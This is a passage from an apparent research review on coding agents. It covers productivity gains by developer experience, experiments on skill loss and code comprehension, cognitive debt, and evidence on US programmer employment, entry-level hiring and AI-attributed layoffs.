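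Developers may take some of the benefit as easier work instead of extra output, which counts of pull requests or hours would not show. Some of METR's participants said that working with AI took less effort, even though it took more time. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, include this possibility in a mathematical model in which people with different skills choose how hard to work.

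### Which kind of experience?

Experience can mean years of programming, familiarity with a particular program or practice with agents, and each may affect the gains differently.

Familiarity with the program probably reduces the gains. The METR developers were slowed most on the tasks they knew best, while an engineer who has just joined a project could save hours by asking an agent how it works. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compares the time seven METR staff spent with Claude Code against an AI model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need without it. According to the analysis, this probably overstates the savings for the same reason: people specialise, so they are faster at their own work than a typical experienced engineer would be.

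But in the second METR experiment, the new developers had a smaller estimated time saving than the returning developers, even though some of the new developers came from smaller and less mature projects, where AI should have helped more. The two estimates are so uncertain that the new developers could actually have saved more.

Experienced developers may gain more than beginners if years of programming teach them to specify a task and recognise a bad answer. This would help most on unfamiliar work, where an engineer has good general judgement but doesn't yet know the details. Consistent with this, Daniotti and colleagues found that developers who used more AI also tried more new combinations of software libraries, and that these gains were concentrated among experienced developers.

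There is little evidence on the effect of practice with agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the only participant in METR's study with more than 50 hours of previous Cursor use was 38% faster with AI. But this is only one person, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

In two days of tests reported in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an agent didn't help professional robotics developers complete more tasks, work faster or produce software that functioned better. The researchers consider inexperience with agents a major reason. By the second day, the agent-assisted code had partly caught up in quality and readability, but the gap in how well it functioned mostly remained. Agent-assisted work matched or beat unaided work on both days in only one task, generating a matrix of robot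 movements, and the developers valued the agent for sparing them repetitive typing. The tests were too short to show how the developers would work with an agent after several months.

Productivity gains also vary widely between organisations. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* cites a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which productivity at least doubled in 25% of organisations and fell in 30%. The paper argues that large improvements require drastic changes to how people develop software. A beginner at a company that has made those changes could easily gain more than an expert at one that hasn't.

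### Harder tasks, newer tools

Better models change what people attempt, which makes gains harder to compare over time. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a second study by Cursor and Sarkar, of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%, and most of the rise in complex requests came in the last six weeks. Developers seem to have used the stronger models first for more of the same work and then for harder work.

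Counting pull requests could hide an expert's gain. An engineer who used to finish five small fixes a week might now finish five difficult features, and the count would be the same. METR avoided this problem in its first trial by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so both groups of tasks contained the same kind of work. That design failed in the second trial, mainly because some developers refused to take part and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted AI.

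All the comparisons by experience here use tools from March 2026 or earlier, and most use much older ones. Stronger agents may help beginners by needing less precise instructions, or help experts by taking on work so large that only an expert can judge it. Randomly assigning developers to work with or without AI for several months would be a better test than randomly assigning AI task by task, though METR warns that even more people would then refuse to join the group without it.

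### Do unequal gains call for different tools?

Even if experts gained twice as much from agents as beginners do, that wouldn't show that they need a different tool, because both groups could be getting their best possible results from the same one. People who gain equally could also need different tools. A hospital's engineer and a hobbyist could each save 20% of their time and still need different permissions, since the engineer's mistakes can harm patients.

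None of these experiments directly tested whether experienced developers and beginners need different tools. A direct test would have both groups try two versions of a tool, one built around plans, diffs and tests and the other around a chat window and a preview. One tool would be enough if both groups did best with the same version, and there would be a case for two interfaces if they did best with different ones, regardless of how much each group gained on average.

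The reasons for the gains are more useful to a designer than their size. If experienced developers do better because they plan first, a shared tool can ask everyone for a plan. The METR developers' complaint about unwritten knowledge suggests that professionals need a way to record why a ten-year-old program has its odd rules, which matters less for a new personal program with little history. If review holds back releases, engineering teams would benefit more from help checking changes than from an agent that writes them faster. Casual users don't have this problem if no colleagues need to review their code.

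## Do coding agents erode programmers' skills?

Productivity figures measure what people produce with an AI tool, but not what they could still do without it. In most of the experiments so far, people who let AI write their code understood it less well or learned less from the task. Many experienced engineers believe their skills are fading, but hardly anyone has tested whether they are right.

### Three meanings of deskilling

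People use "deskilling", the loss of skill from work, to describe three different problems. A junior developer who has always had an agent may never learn to debug. A senior engineer who used to debug well may get worse at it. An employer may redesign the job to require less skill, perhaps by leaving the debugging to agents and hiring someone cheaper to pass on the agents' results.

Failure to form skills, loss of existing skills, and job redesign can each occur without the others, and each calls for different evidence. Researchers can test whether skills are forming by teaching the same material to people with and without AI and comparing their results. They would have to test the same experienced people more than once to see whether skills are fading. Job redesign would show up in what employers ask for, even if no individual programmer had become worse.

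The argument about job redesign is older than coding agents. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the Marxist writer Harry Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, so that a few experts plan and everyone else does simple tasks that are easier to control and cheaper to staff. The sociologist Philip Kraft applied this argument to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He thought companies were splitting programming into design work for a few analysts and routine work for many coders. In his view, structured programming, a method of building programs from a small set of standard patterns, served the same purpose as an assembly line.

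The main objection is that technology also creates new skilled work. Structured programming is now part of any good programmer's training, and new specialities, such as network security, emerged in the decades after Kraft's book. Agents may also be creating skilled work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what an AI produces.

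Programmers and agents also divide the work differently from Braverman's workers and managers. In Anthropic's large study of Claude Code sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution decisions to the agent. If planning takes more skill than execution, as Braverman believed, people have so far kept the more skilled work. That is reassuring only if they can plan well without having learned to execute the plans themselves.

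### Learning a new library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI stops developers from learning. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least once a week for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, working from a short tutorial. One randomly chosen group had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole answer if asked, and the other group had no AI.

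Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though people often quote it as "17% lower". The AI group had finished the task before the quiz about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

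The gap was widest on debugging. In its account of the trial, Anthropic suggests that participants without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
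| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and did the coding themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

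The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So using AI did not in itself prevent learning. However, people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable. The groups are also tiny. The newsletter Engineer's Codex points out that the 86% score comes from two people.

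Engineer's Codex also objects that the quiz left out writing code, which is what AI helps with most, and that the trial measured how much people absorbed from one short tutorial. The omission matters less if agents will write most of the code, because people will then mainly need to read it and find its faults. The short timescale is a more serious limit, because a quiz given straight after the task can't measure what people remembered a month later or how good they became at programming.

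The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, not a coding agent. An agent would have edited the files and run the program itself, leaving participants even less to do. That could make the loss of learning worse, though a newer model might also explain Trio better to anyone who asked. Commercial bias is less of a concern than usual because a company that sells coding agents is unlikely to have wanted this result.

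### What later experiments found

Several later experiments tested related questions with a longer delay, a real agent or more experienced participants. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) analysed 55 computer science students who had completed three short programming tasks with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it, scoring 41% against 53% on a quiz straight afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later.

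The ChatGPT group had learned less to start with but did not seem to forget any faster. Both quizzes used the same ten questions, though, so the first gave both groups some practice for the second. Bergh and Vassar also describe an early study of beginners learning Python in which AI had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

*(Im)Paired Programming* reports a large loss of understanding among students who used a coding agent. The 54 students in the analysis built a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that would give only general snippets of up to five lines. When tested afterwards on their own code, the agent users scored much lower, even though they could have read every change in a diff.

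How the agent users worked seemed to matter here too. Those who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65% on the questions about their code, while those who first translated the requirements into programming terms averaged 74%. Both groups had scored about the same on a test of background knowledge. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file also understood more than those who let changes through automatically (78% against 62%), but they also had more background knowledge. Even the people who approved changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average, so reading code carefully may not fully replace writing it.

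These students answered questions about one program. Someone can forget how their tic-tac-toe game works and still be a good web developer, so the result is better evidence about understanding of that program than about programming skill.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, included professional developers among their 35 participants. Each participant wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then hid errors in all three pieces and asked the participants to find them:

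| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

People knew their AI-assisted code less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's. The assistant also saved them about ten minutes of writing, while searching for errors took only half a minute longer. That is an excellent trade on a task this small, but it could be a poor one in a large system, where someone spends extra time whenever the code needs changing. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and added that this was a problem for their future self.

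Not every study has found a loss of skill. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 participants in which AI made no major difference to overall comprehension. But participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they could use it, and struggled to apply what they had done to something new.

Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that people who delegate a programming task understand less of it afterwards. They don't show that years of delegating make someone a weaker programmer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for longer-term effects by comparing records of how different cohorts practised. It found a real shift in practice style between cohorts, but could not establish that AI had caused it.

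Some beginners may learn faster with AI. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that junior colleagues now asked them fewer questions, but thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

### Are experienced engineers getting rusty?

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some thought they were losing skills. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but added that the skills could come back if they were ever needed.

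Another said that people who debug by hand read a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but build up a picture of the whole system along the way. They miss this when an agent goes straight to the cause of a bug. A third used to explore every setting of a new tool, and now had to ask the AI about things they could once have recalled in conversation.

The same survey also found engineers gaining skills, or at least getting work done in areas they used to avoid. Some who normally worked on servers and databases were building user interfaces. Others said quick experiments with the AI had helped them learn. An engineer who loses some depth in one area but gains breadth in several others has not obviously become less skilled.

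The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company whose product they were discussing. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. Above all, the survey asked people about their skills but didn't test those skills.

In *Stack Underflow*, an essay for the magazine The New Atlantis, Jarett Malouf (2026) describes an informal test of his own skills. After more than ten years of coding, he tried a simple programming test and got stuck almost at once. He could have explained the solution to someone else, but he couldn't write it, and he gave up. He concludes that the industry is in the middle of a "de-skilling epidemic".

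One programmer's poor result on a coding test can't show that coding agents erode skills. Programmers crammed for such tests long before AI because the exercises have little in common with daily work. His account does suggest that the ability to write code may fade before the ability to design it, though he admits that he also leaves the thinking to an agent for some of his work.

Larger surveys have the same weakness as Anthropic's. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 64.2% of practitioners named skill degradation as a problem, but cautions that their answers don't establish any measurable change in ability.

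Programmers may be practising some skills less when they use AI. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, most of them software engineers, to describe programming with and without AI. They said that with AI they spent less effort breaking problems into parts, searched documentation less, used a debugger less and talked less with colleagues about technical problems. They reported only small differences in how much they wrote, fixed and reorganised code.

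The changes were larger among people with at least five years' experience. This could mean that experts have more skill to lose, or that they are better able to notice a change. Of the 14 less experienced people, 12 had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little earlier experience to compare with.

The evidence closest to a direct measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Critics replied that the patients had changed too, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of the doctors' performance had not significantly declined. For software, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry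 usage data and self-reports.

METR's difficulty in finding developers willing to work without AI is also inconclusive, because people may refuse to do something they could still do well. A proper test would have experienced engineers solve comparable problems without AI every few months, and would compare heavy users of AI with light ones. It would need to cover debugging and design as well as writing code, since these skills may fade at different rates.

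### The paradox of supervision

Losing coding skills matters because engineers have to supervise the agent. Supervising it well may require the same skills that heavy use of it may weaken, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision" in the survey of its staff. One engineer was more concerned about being able to use AI safely than about being able to work without it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still leave operators the jobs they couldn't automate, which are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Handling a failure usually takes more skill than normal running, but the operators no longer get practice from running the process themselves.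 Bainbridge also noted that people are bad at watching for rare events. Anthropic's testers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

She also saw a problem that would take a generation to appear. Early automated plants worked well partly because their operators had learned to run the process by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. Software may now be in the same position. A senior engineer told Anthropic that they mainly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, and that they had gained that knowledge by doing software engineering "the hard way".

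A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), described a "Catch-22" in which people need experience to use AI well but have to gain that experience without AI doing the work. A fall in entry-level hiring would make this worse, because fewer people would get any experience.

Programmers have some advantages over Bainbridge's operators. A pilot may have seconds to respond, but a programmer can usually restore yesterday's version and spend a day working out what went wrong, with help from automated tests and perhaps a second agent. Programmers are most like those operators when a live service fails at night and the agent can't fix it. If agents become more reliable, such failures will be rarer, but the ones that remain will probably be difficult.

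The paradox also weakens one argument for giving professionals their own tools. If engineers lose the ability to read code well, or never acquire it, a professional tool built around diffs will make them feel in control without giving them much actual control, as permission requests already do for many users.

### Can people learn to supervise without learning to code?

Some engineers think the worry about losing skills is misplaced. One told Anthropic that the worry assumes coding will someday go back to the way it was, which they didn't expect. Their argument resembles the earlier comparison with compilers. Most programmers no longer know how to manage memory by hand, yet they build larger systems than their predecessors did. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that developers will review and coordinate the work of several agents. It also reports a suggestion that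 agents will hold the software engineering knowledge, while people hold knowledge of the organisation and its goals.

This is a good answer for people who already know how to program. An engineer who forgets the exact syntax for a loop has lost little if they can still write a clear specification and recognise a bad design. It's a weaker answer for beginners, because nearly all of today's experts in specification, review and system design learned to code first.

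The evidence on specification is mixed. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues had students build applications without seeing any code, those who knew more computer science did better. In a combined analysis, leaving aside the overlap between the two, that knowledge explained about twice as much of the difference between students as writing skill did. But the researchers tested what the students knew, not how they had learned it. They also cite a study of beginners' prompts in which the amount of relevant information predicted success better than technical vocabulary did. A lawyer who is used to spelling out every condition in a contract may be good at providing such information without ever having written code.

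Code review seems harder to learn without writing code. Reviewers have to recognise faults, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind in debugging. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions scored very well, which suggests that people can learn from code they didn't write. But the careful reviewers in *(Im)Paired Programming* still understood less than the people who wrote more of the code themselves.

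There seems to be no comparable experiment on system design, and one would be hard to run because people take years to become good at it. Mali's respondents said they broke problems down less when they had AI, which is some cause for concern because breaking problems down is a large part of design. If people hand over the planning as well as the coding, they won't be practising the skills that are supposed to replace coding.

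Answering this question requires a trial that lasts at least a year. One group of beginners would learn to program by hand before using agents, while the other would spend the same time on specification, review and design, using agents from the start. Both groups would then supervise an agent on a large project with hidden faults. If the second group caught as many faults as the first, that would suggest beginners can safely skip hand coding.

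Until someone runs that study, there is a reasonable case for caution, and some developers already practise it. Seven of Oertel's participants said they avoided AI coding in hobby projects or when learning something new, because they wanted to stay in control and understand the result. Some of the Anthropic engineers occasionally set themselves problems to solve without Claude. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes that agents should help developers keep learning as they work.

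### Cognitive debt

A team can gradually lose its shared understanding of its software even if every member is still an excellent programmer. Researchers call this cognitive debt (Storey, 2026, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*), by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that messy, hastily written code creates later.

Storey's example is a student team that was building a product quickly until the eighth week, when even simple changes began to break things. The students blamed messy code. When she talked to them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were meant to fit together. They had lost the understanding of the program that Peter Naur thought programmers carry mainly in their heads.

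The students had also failed to write their reasons down, which Storey calls intent debt. The distinction is useful because the three debts have different remedies. An agent can tidy messy code, and a team can rebuild its understanding by studying the system. But if nobody recorded why a discount applies only to orders placed before noon, it may be impossible for a person or an agent to find out.

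Storey accepts that none of this is new. Programmers have always inherited old systems and copied code they only half understood, and no one person has to understand everything as long as the team does collectively. But the speed has changed. People who write code themselves, even badly, learn something about it, whereas people can accept an agent's code and learn almost nothing. Because the code works, they may not notice what they're missing.

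*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources on the problem, mostly articles by practitioners. The writers describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and hard work that piles up on the few people who still understand it. One writer says a ten-minute repair can turn into a four-hour investigation. These writers chose to write about cognitive debt, so the review can't show how common it is. Many were also responding to a post by Storey that popularised the term in February 2026, a month before publication peaked, though the review excluded articles that only restated her position.

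For some programs, it may not matter that nobody understands the code, because agents will maintain it. But the agents in the EvoClaw benchmark did badly at long-running maintenance, and an engineer responsible for a payment system still has to be able to explain it to a customer or a regulator.

The practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed recommend keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, recording the reason for each change, and releasing only code that at least one person can explain. Storey suggests that developers take turns explaining code they didn't write. She warns against letting AI produce all the explanations, since a team can have complete documentation that nobody has absorbed. These ideas are sensible, but they are based on experience and argument rather than trials.

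How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on how long the software will last and who relies on it. Nobody needs to understand a script that renames photographs once and is then deleted. The accountant never understood the code of the invoice program, so the debt was there from the first day, but it did no harm until the firm came to depend on the program. The accountant does know the rules for matching invoices with payments, and why each one exists, and could list them without any programming skill. The engineer who inherits the program would then not have to guess the rules from the code.

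## What has happened to programmers' jobs and pay?

US employers have kept adding programmers since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but more slowly than before, and they now employ fewer of the youngest ones. Generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, probably explains part of this. It is hard to say how much, because interest rates, a tax change and the end of a pandemic hiring boom affected software companies at about the same time.

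### More programmers, fewer beginners

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. Vacancies also look healthy in July's figures from CompTIA, a technology trade association, which CBINEWS covers in *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). But Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that young developers have mostly not benefited from the recovery in job listings.

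| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average developer pay | About $148,000, slightly up | Reported September 2026 | Lemire |
| Job ads for software developers | 46,082 | July 2026 | CBINEWS |
| Unemployment in technology occupations | 2.8% (4.3% nationally) | July 2026 | CBINEWS |
| Software job listings | Up 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles | Reported October 2026 | Tech Times UK |
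| Employment of young developers | Down 20% | Reported October 2026 | Tech Times UK |

Some of these figures can miss problems beginners face. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Average pay can also rise because companies employ fewer juniors. If five juniors earn $100,000 each and five seniors earn $200,000 each, the average is $150,000. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to $162,500, even though nobody got a raise.

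The wider job market is weak as well. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Young people suffer most when companies stop hiring, whatever the reason, because they don't yet have jobs.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) tried to separate programmers' problems from those of their industries. The two Federal Reserve economists used a monthly government survey of households and counted as "coders" everyone in occupations that rely heavily on programming. They then calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. For example, if 60% of coders work in an industry that shrinks by 2% and 40% work in one that grows by 3%, the expected change is 0.6 ×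 (−2%) + 0.4 × 3% = 0. If coder employment falls by 3% instead, something must have affected coders in particular.

By this method, coder employment is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT's release. The calculation removes the effect of high interest rates or earlier over-hiring if these shrank whole industries evenly. But it can't separate AI from anything else that reduced demand for programmers relative to their colleagues. The tax change may have done so, because from 2022 US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it.

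The total also varies by source. ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, found that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. Crane and Soto's broader group, which includes some scientists and mathematicians, grew over the same period.

### The payroll study

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They divided occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

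Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Relative to the other groups, employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% covers all exposed occupations, not just programming. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a monthly update on software developers from the same source. In October 2026, the lab reported large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers. Comparing age groups within one occupation is useful because a general slump in software should hurt developers of every age.

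On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of their paper (2025) reported a relative decline of 13%, but that figure was adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with the 19% would overstate the gap's growth.

For young workers, the difference between exposed occupations and others came mostly from hiring, where a gap opened after 2022, rather than from losing jobs they already had. They left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay changed little with exposure. Young software developers were a slight exception, since their pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a time, but companies may simply have stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones. The pay data leave out bonuses and company shares, which can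 be a large part of a programmer's income.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early signs of AI's effects, not estimates of what AI caused. They compare occupations, and those more exposed to AI also differ from the rest in many other ways. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and that two papers found hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those two events.

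To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how far the gap shrank when they compared occupations that were similar in other respects:

| What the comparison allows for | Employment change at ages 22–25, most exposed occupations relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work, measured by job ads | −15 points |
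| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, which kept growing long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how much software companies depended on cheap borrowing.

Education matters much more. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties. But a degree mostly certifies the kind of written, standardised knowledge that language models are good at, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The researchers treat the two estimates, −18 and −9, as a range.

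Over-hiring is clear in the data. The most exposed occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed in the early pandemic and have since lost about 30. They had lost the original 13-point gain by about November 2022. They lost the other 17 or so points afterwards, which a simple correction for over-hiring would not explain.

The gap also remained almost unchanged when the researchers left out computer occupations, and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. They count this as evidence against both over-hiring in technology and the tax change. It is good evidence that neither explains the pattern across the whole economy, but it doesn't help much with programmers, because the test excludes them. AI could be the main reason that companies employ fewer young customer service agents, while the tax change and the end of the boom could matter more than AI in software. Neither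 the tax change nor the end of the boom explains by itself why older developers kept gaining jobs, although companies that need to save money often cancel graduate recruitment first.

Timing is another reason for caution. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls in an earlier revision of the paper, and that other factors probably drove the earlier losses. That fits the history of the tools, since most programmers in 2023 had autocomplete and a chat window.

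Across the whole economy, national surveys show a much smaller gap than ADP's records do. In professional, information and financial services, the two gaps are nearly the same, at 21 and 23 points. Many programmers work in these industries, so the ADP figures are probably a better guide to programmers' prospects than to those of workers in general.

### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using online résumés and job ads covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up under 4% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

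Between 2015 and 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. From early 2023 it fell behind at adopters, and after six quarters the gap was about 9%, while senior employment kept rising. Such a gap could arise without anyone losing a job, for example if other firms had expanded their junior staff by 10% and adopters by about 1%. The gap arose mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, and their juniors became less likely to leave.

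This design accounts for some other possible causes better than the payroll study does. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors in the same firm at the same time, so the effects of a firm's general money troubles should largely cancel out. They also controlled for trends among juniors in each industry, which adjusts for much of the over-hiring in technology. To check the role of interest rates, they tested whether junior employment at adopting firms had responded more strongly to past surprises from the Federal Reserve, and found no sign that it had. The tax change is harder to rule out. Controlling for industry removes its effect only if it affected adopters and their competitors equally, and firms that adopt AI may well do more software development.

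The fall also began suspiciously early, within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, though the study can't test this directly. If those firms were too optimistic, some junior jobs could come back. The study also misses firms whose staff used AI without the firm recruiting specifically for it, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. Repeating the study would be harder now that nearly everyone uses the tools.

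Their explanation also shows how demand for juniors could fall even though several experiments found that beginners gain most from AI on a given task, as the Copilot trials hinted. If each junior finishes the routine work faster and there is no more of it to do, a firm needs fewer of them. Juniors could still keep their place by taking over work that seniors used to do, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found little evidence of this in job ads, while tasks that AI could do were disappearing from the ads for juniors.

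### Layoffs blamed on AI

Several software companies have said AI allowed them to cut staff. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines layoffs attributed to AI. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, also cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. About 150 of those jobs were in a single augmented reality division, which is not where coding agents would cause cuts. When the press linked 3,000 cuts at the software company Intuit to AI, its chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

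New York State asks companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none said yes. By late May 2026, the coffee company Nespresso was the only one that had. Its 46 affected workers were about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 laid off. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may have reasons not to tick the box, but it is striking that firms would credit AI when talking to investors and not on an official form.

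They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had actually put to use. This supports the charge that companies exaggerate what AI can do. But programmers can lose their jobs even when their employers are wrong about AI.

Layoffs also don't capture most of the effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. Their evidence against the claim that agents have already caused mass layoffs is strong, but it doesn't conflict with either hiring study.

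### Why agents might not replace engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, describe software work as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, design and write the code, and then deliver the software, which includes testing, maintaining and being accountable for it. Agents have reduced the work in the middle layer, designing and writing code. They think the outer layers will remain hard to automate even with better models, because someone has to weigh what customers want against what the business needs and the law allows, and someone has to be accountable if the software fails. Both depend on a deep understanding of the system, which takes people time to build.

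Their main evidence includes Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents have multiplied the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. It also includes a 2019 paper that put the share of their time developers spend coding at between 9% and 61%, depending on the study. If coding was never most of a programmer's work, automating it can't eliminate most programming jobs.

Optimists also expect cheaper software to increase demand. Each program needs less work, but people may want so many more programs that total employment grows. If agents double what an engineer can produce, employment rises only if demand more than doubles. Companies would need 25% fewer engineers if demand grew by half, and 50% more if it tripled. The historical record supports the optimists, since US programmer employment rose from almost nothing in 1950 to millions while programmers became much more productive.

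### The case for larger losses

Even if engineers still do all the work other than coding, there could be far fewer jobs. The effect depends on where coding's share of their time falls in the range from 9% to 61%. If coding takes 9% of an engineer's time and becomes instant, the engineer can produce about 10% more. If it takes 61%, the engineer can produce about 2.6 times as much, and a company with steady demand could do the same work with two fifths of the staff.

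A bank also needs people to be accountable for its payment system, but perhaps not many. If agents write the code, run the tests and draft the plans, one engineer might be responsible for what used to take a team of six. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use AI to make it too, so people move on to harder decisions. That is a good reason to think human judgement will stay valuable, but it doesn't settle how many people a company will pay to exercise it.

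Agents can work in the outer layers too. A survey reported by Kerner found that many organisations already rely on them for code review. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in June 2026, base part of their case on how unreliable "today's AI" is. As they argue, laws and professional norms can keep people in charge even if reliability improves, but companies under competitive pressure may prefer to keep very few people.

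The evidence on demand is mixed so far. Coder employment has kept growing, but more slowly, which suggests that demand hasn't made up for whatever has been holding hiring back. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to respond in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products.

So far, the evidence favors the optimists on total employment and the pessimists on entry-level jobs. The payroll data end in June 2026, before the strongest current agents came out, so they aren't enough to predict what happens next.

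### Who gains and who is exposed

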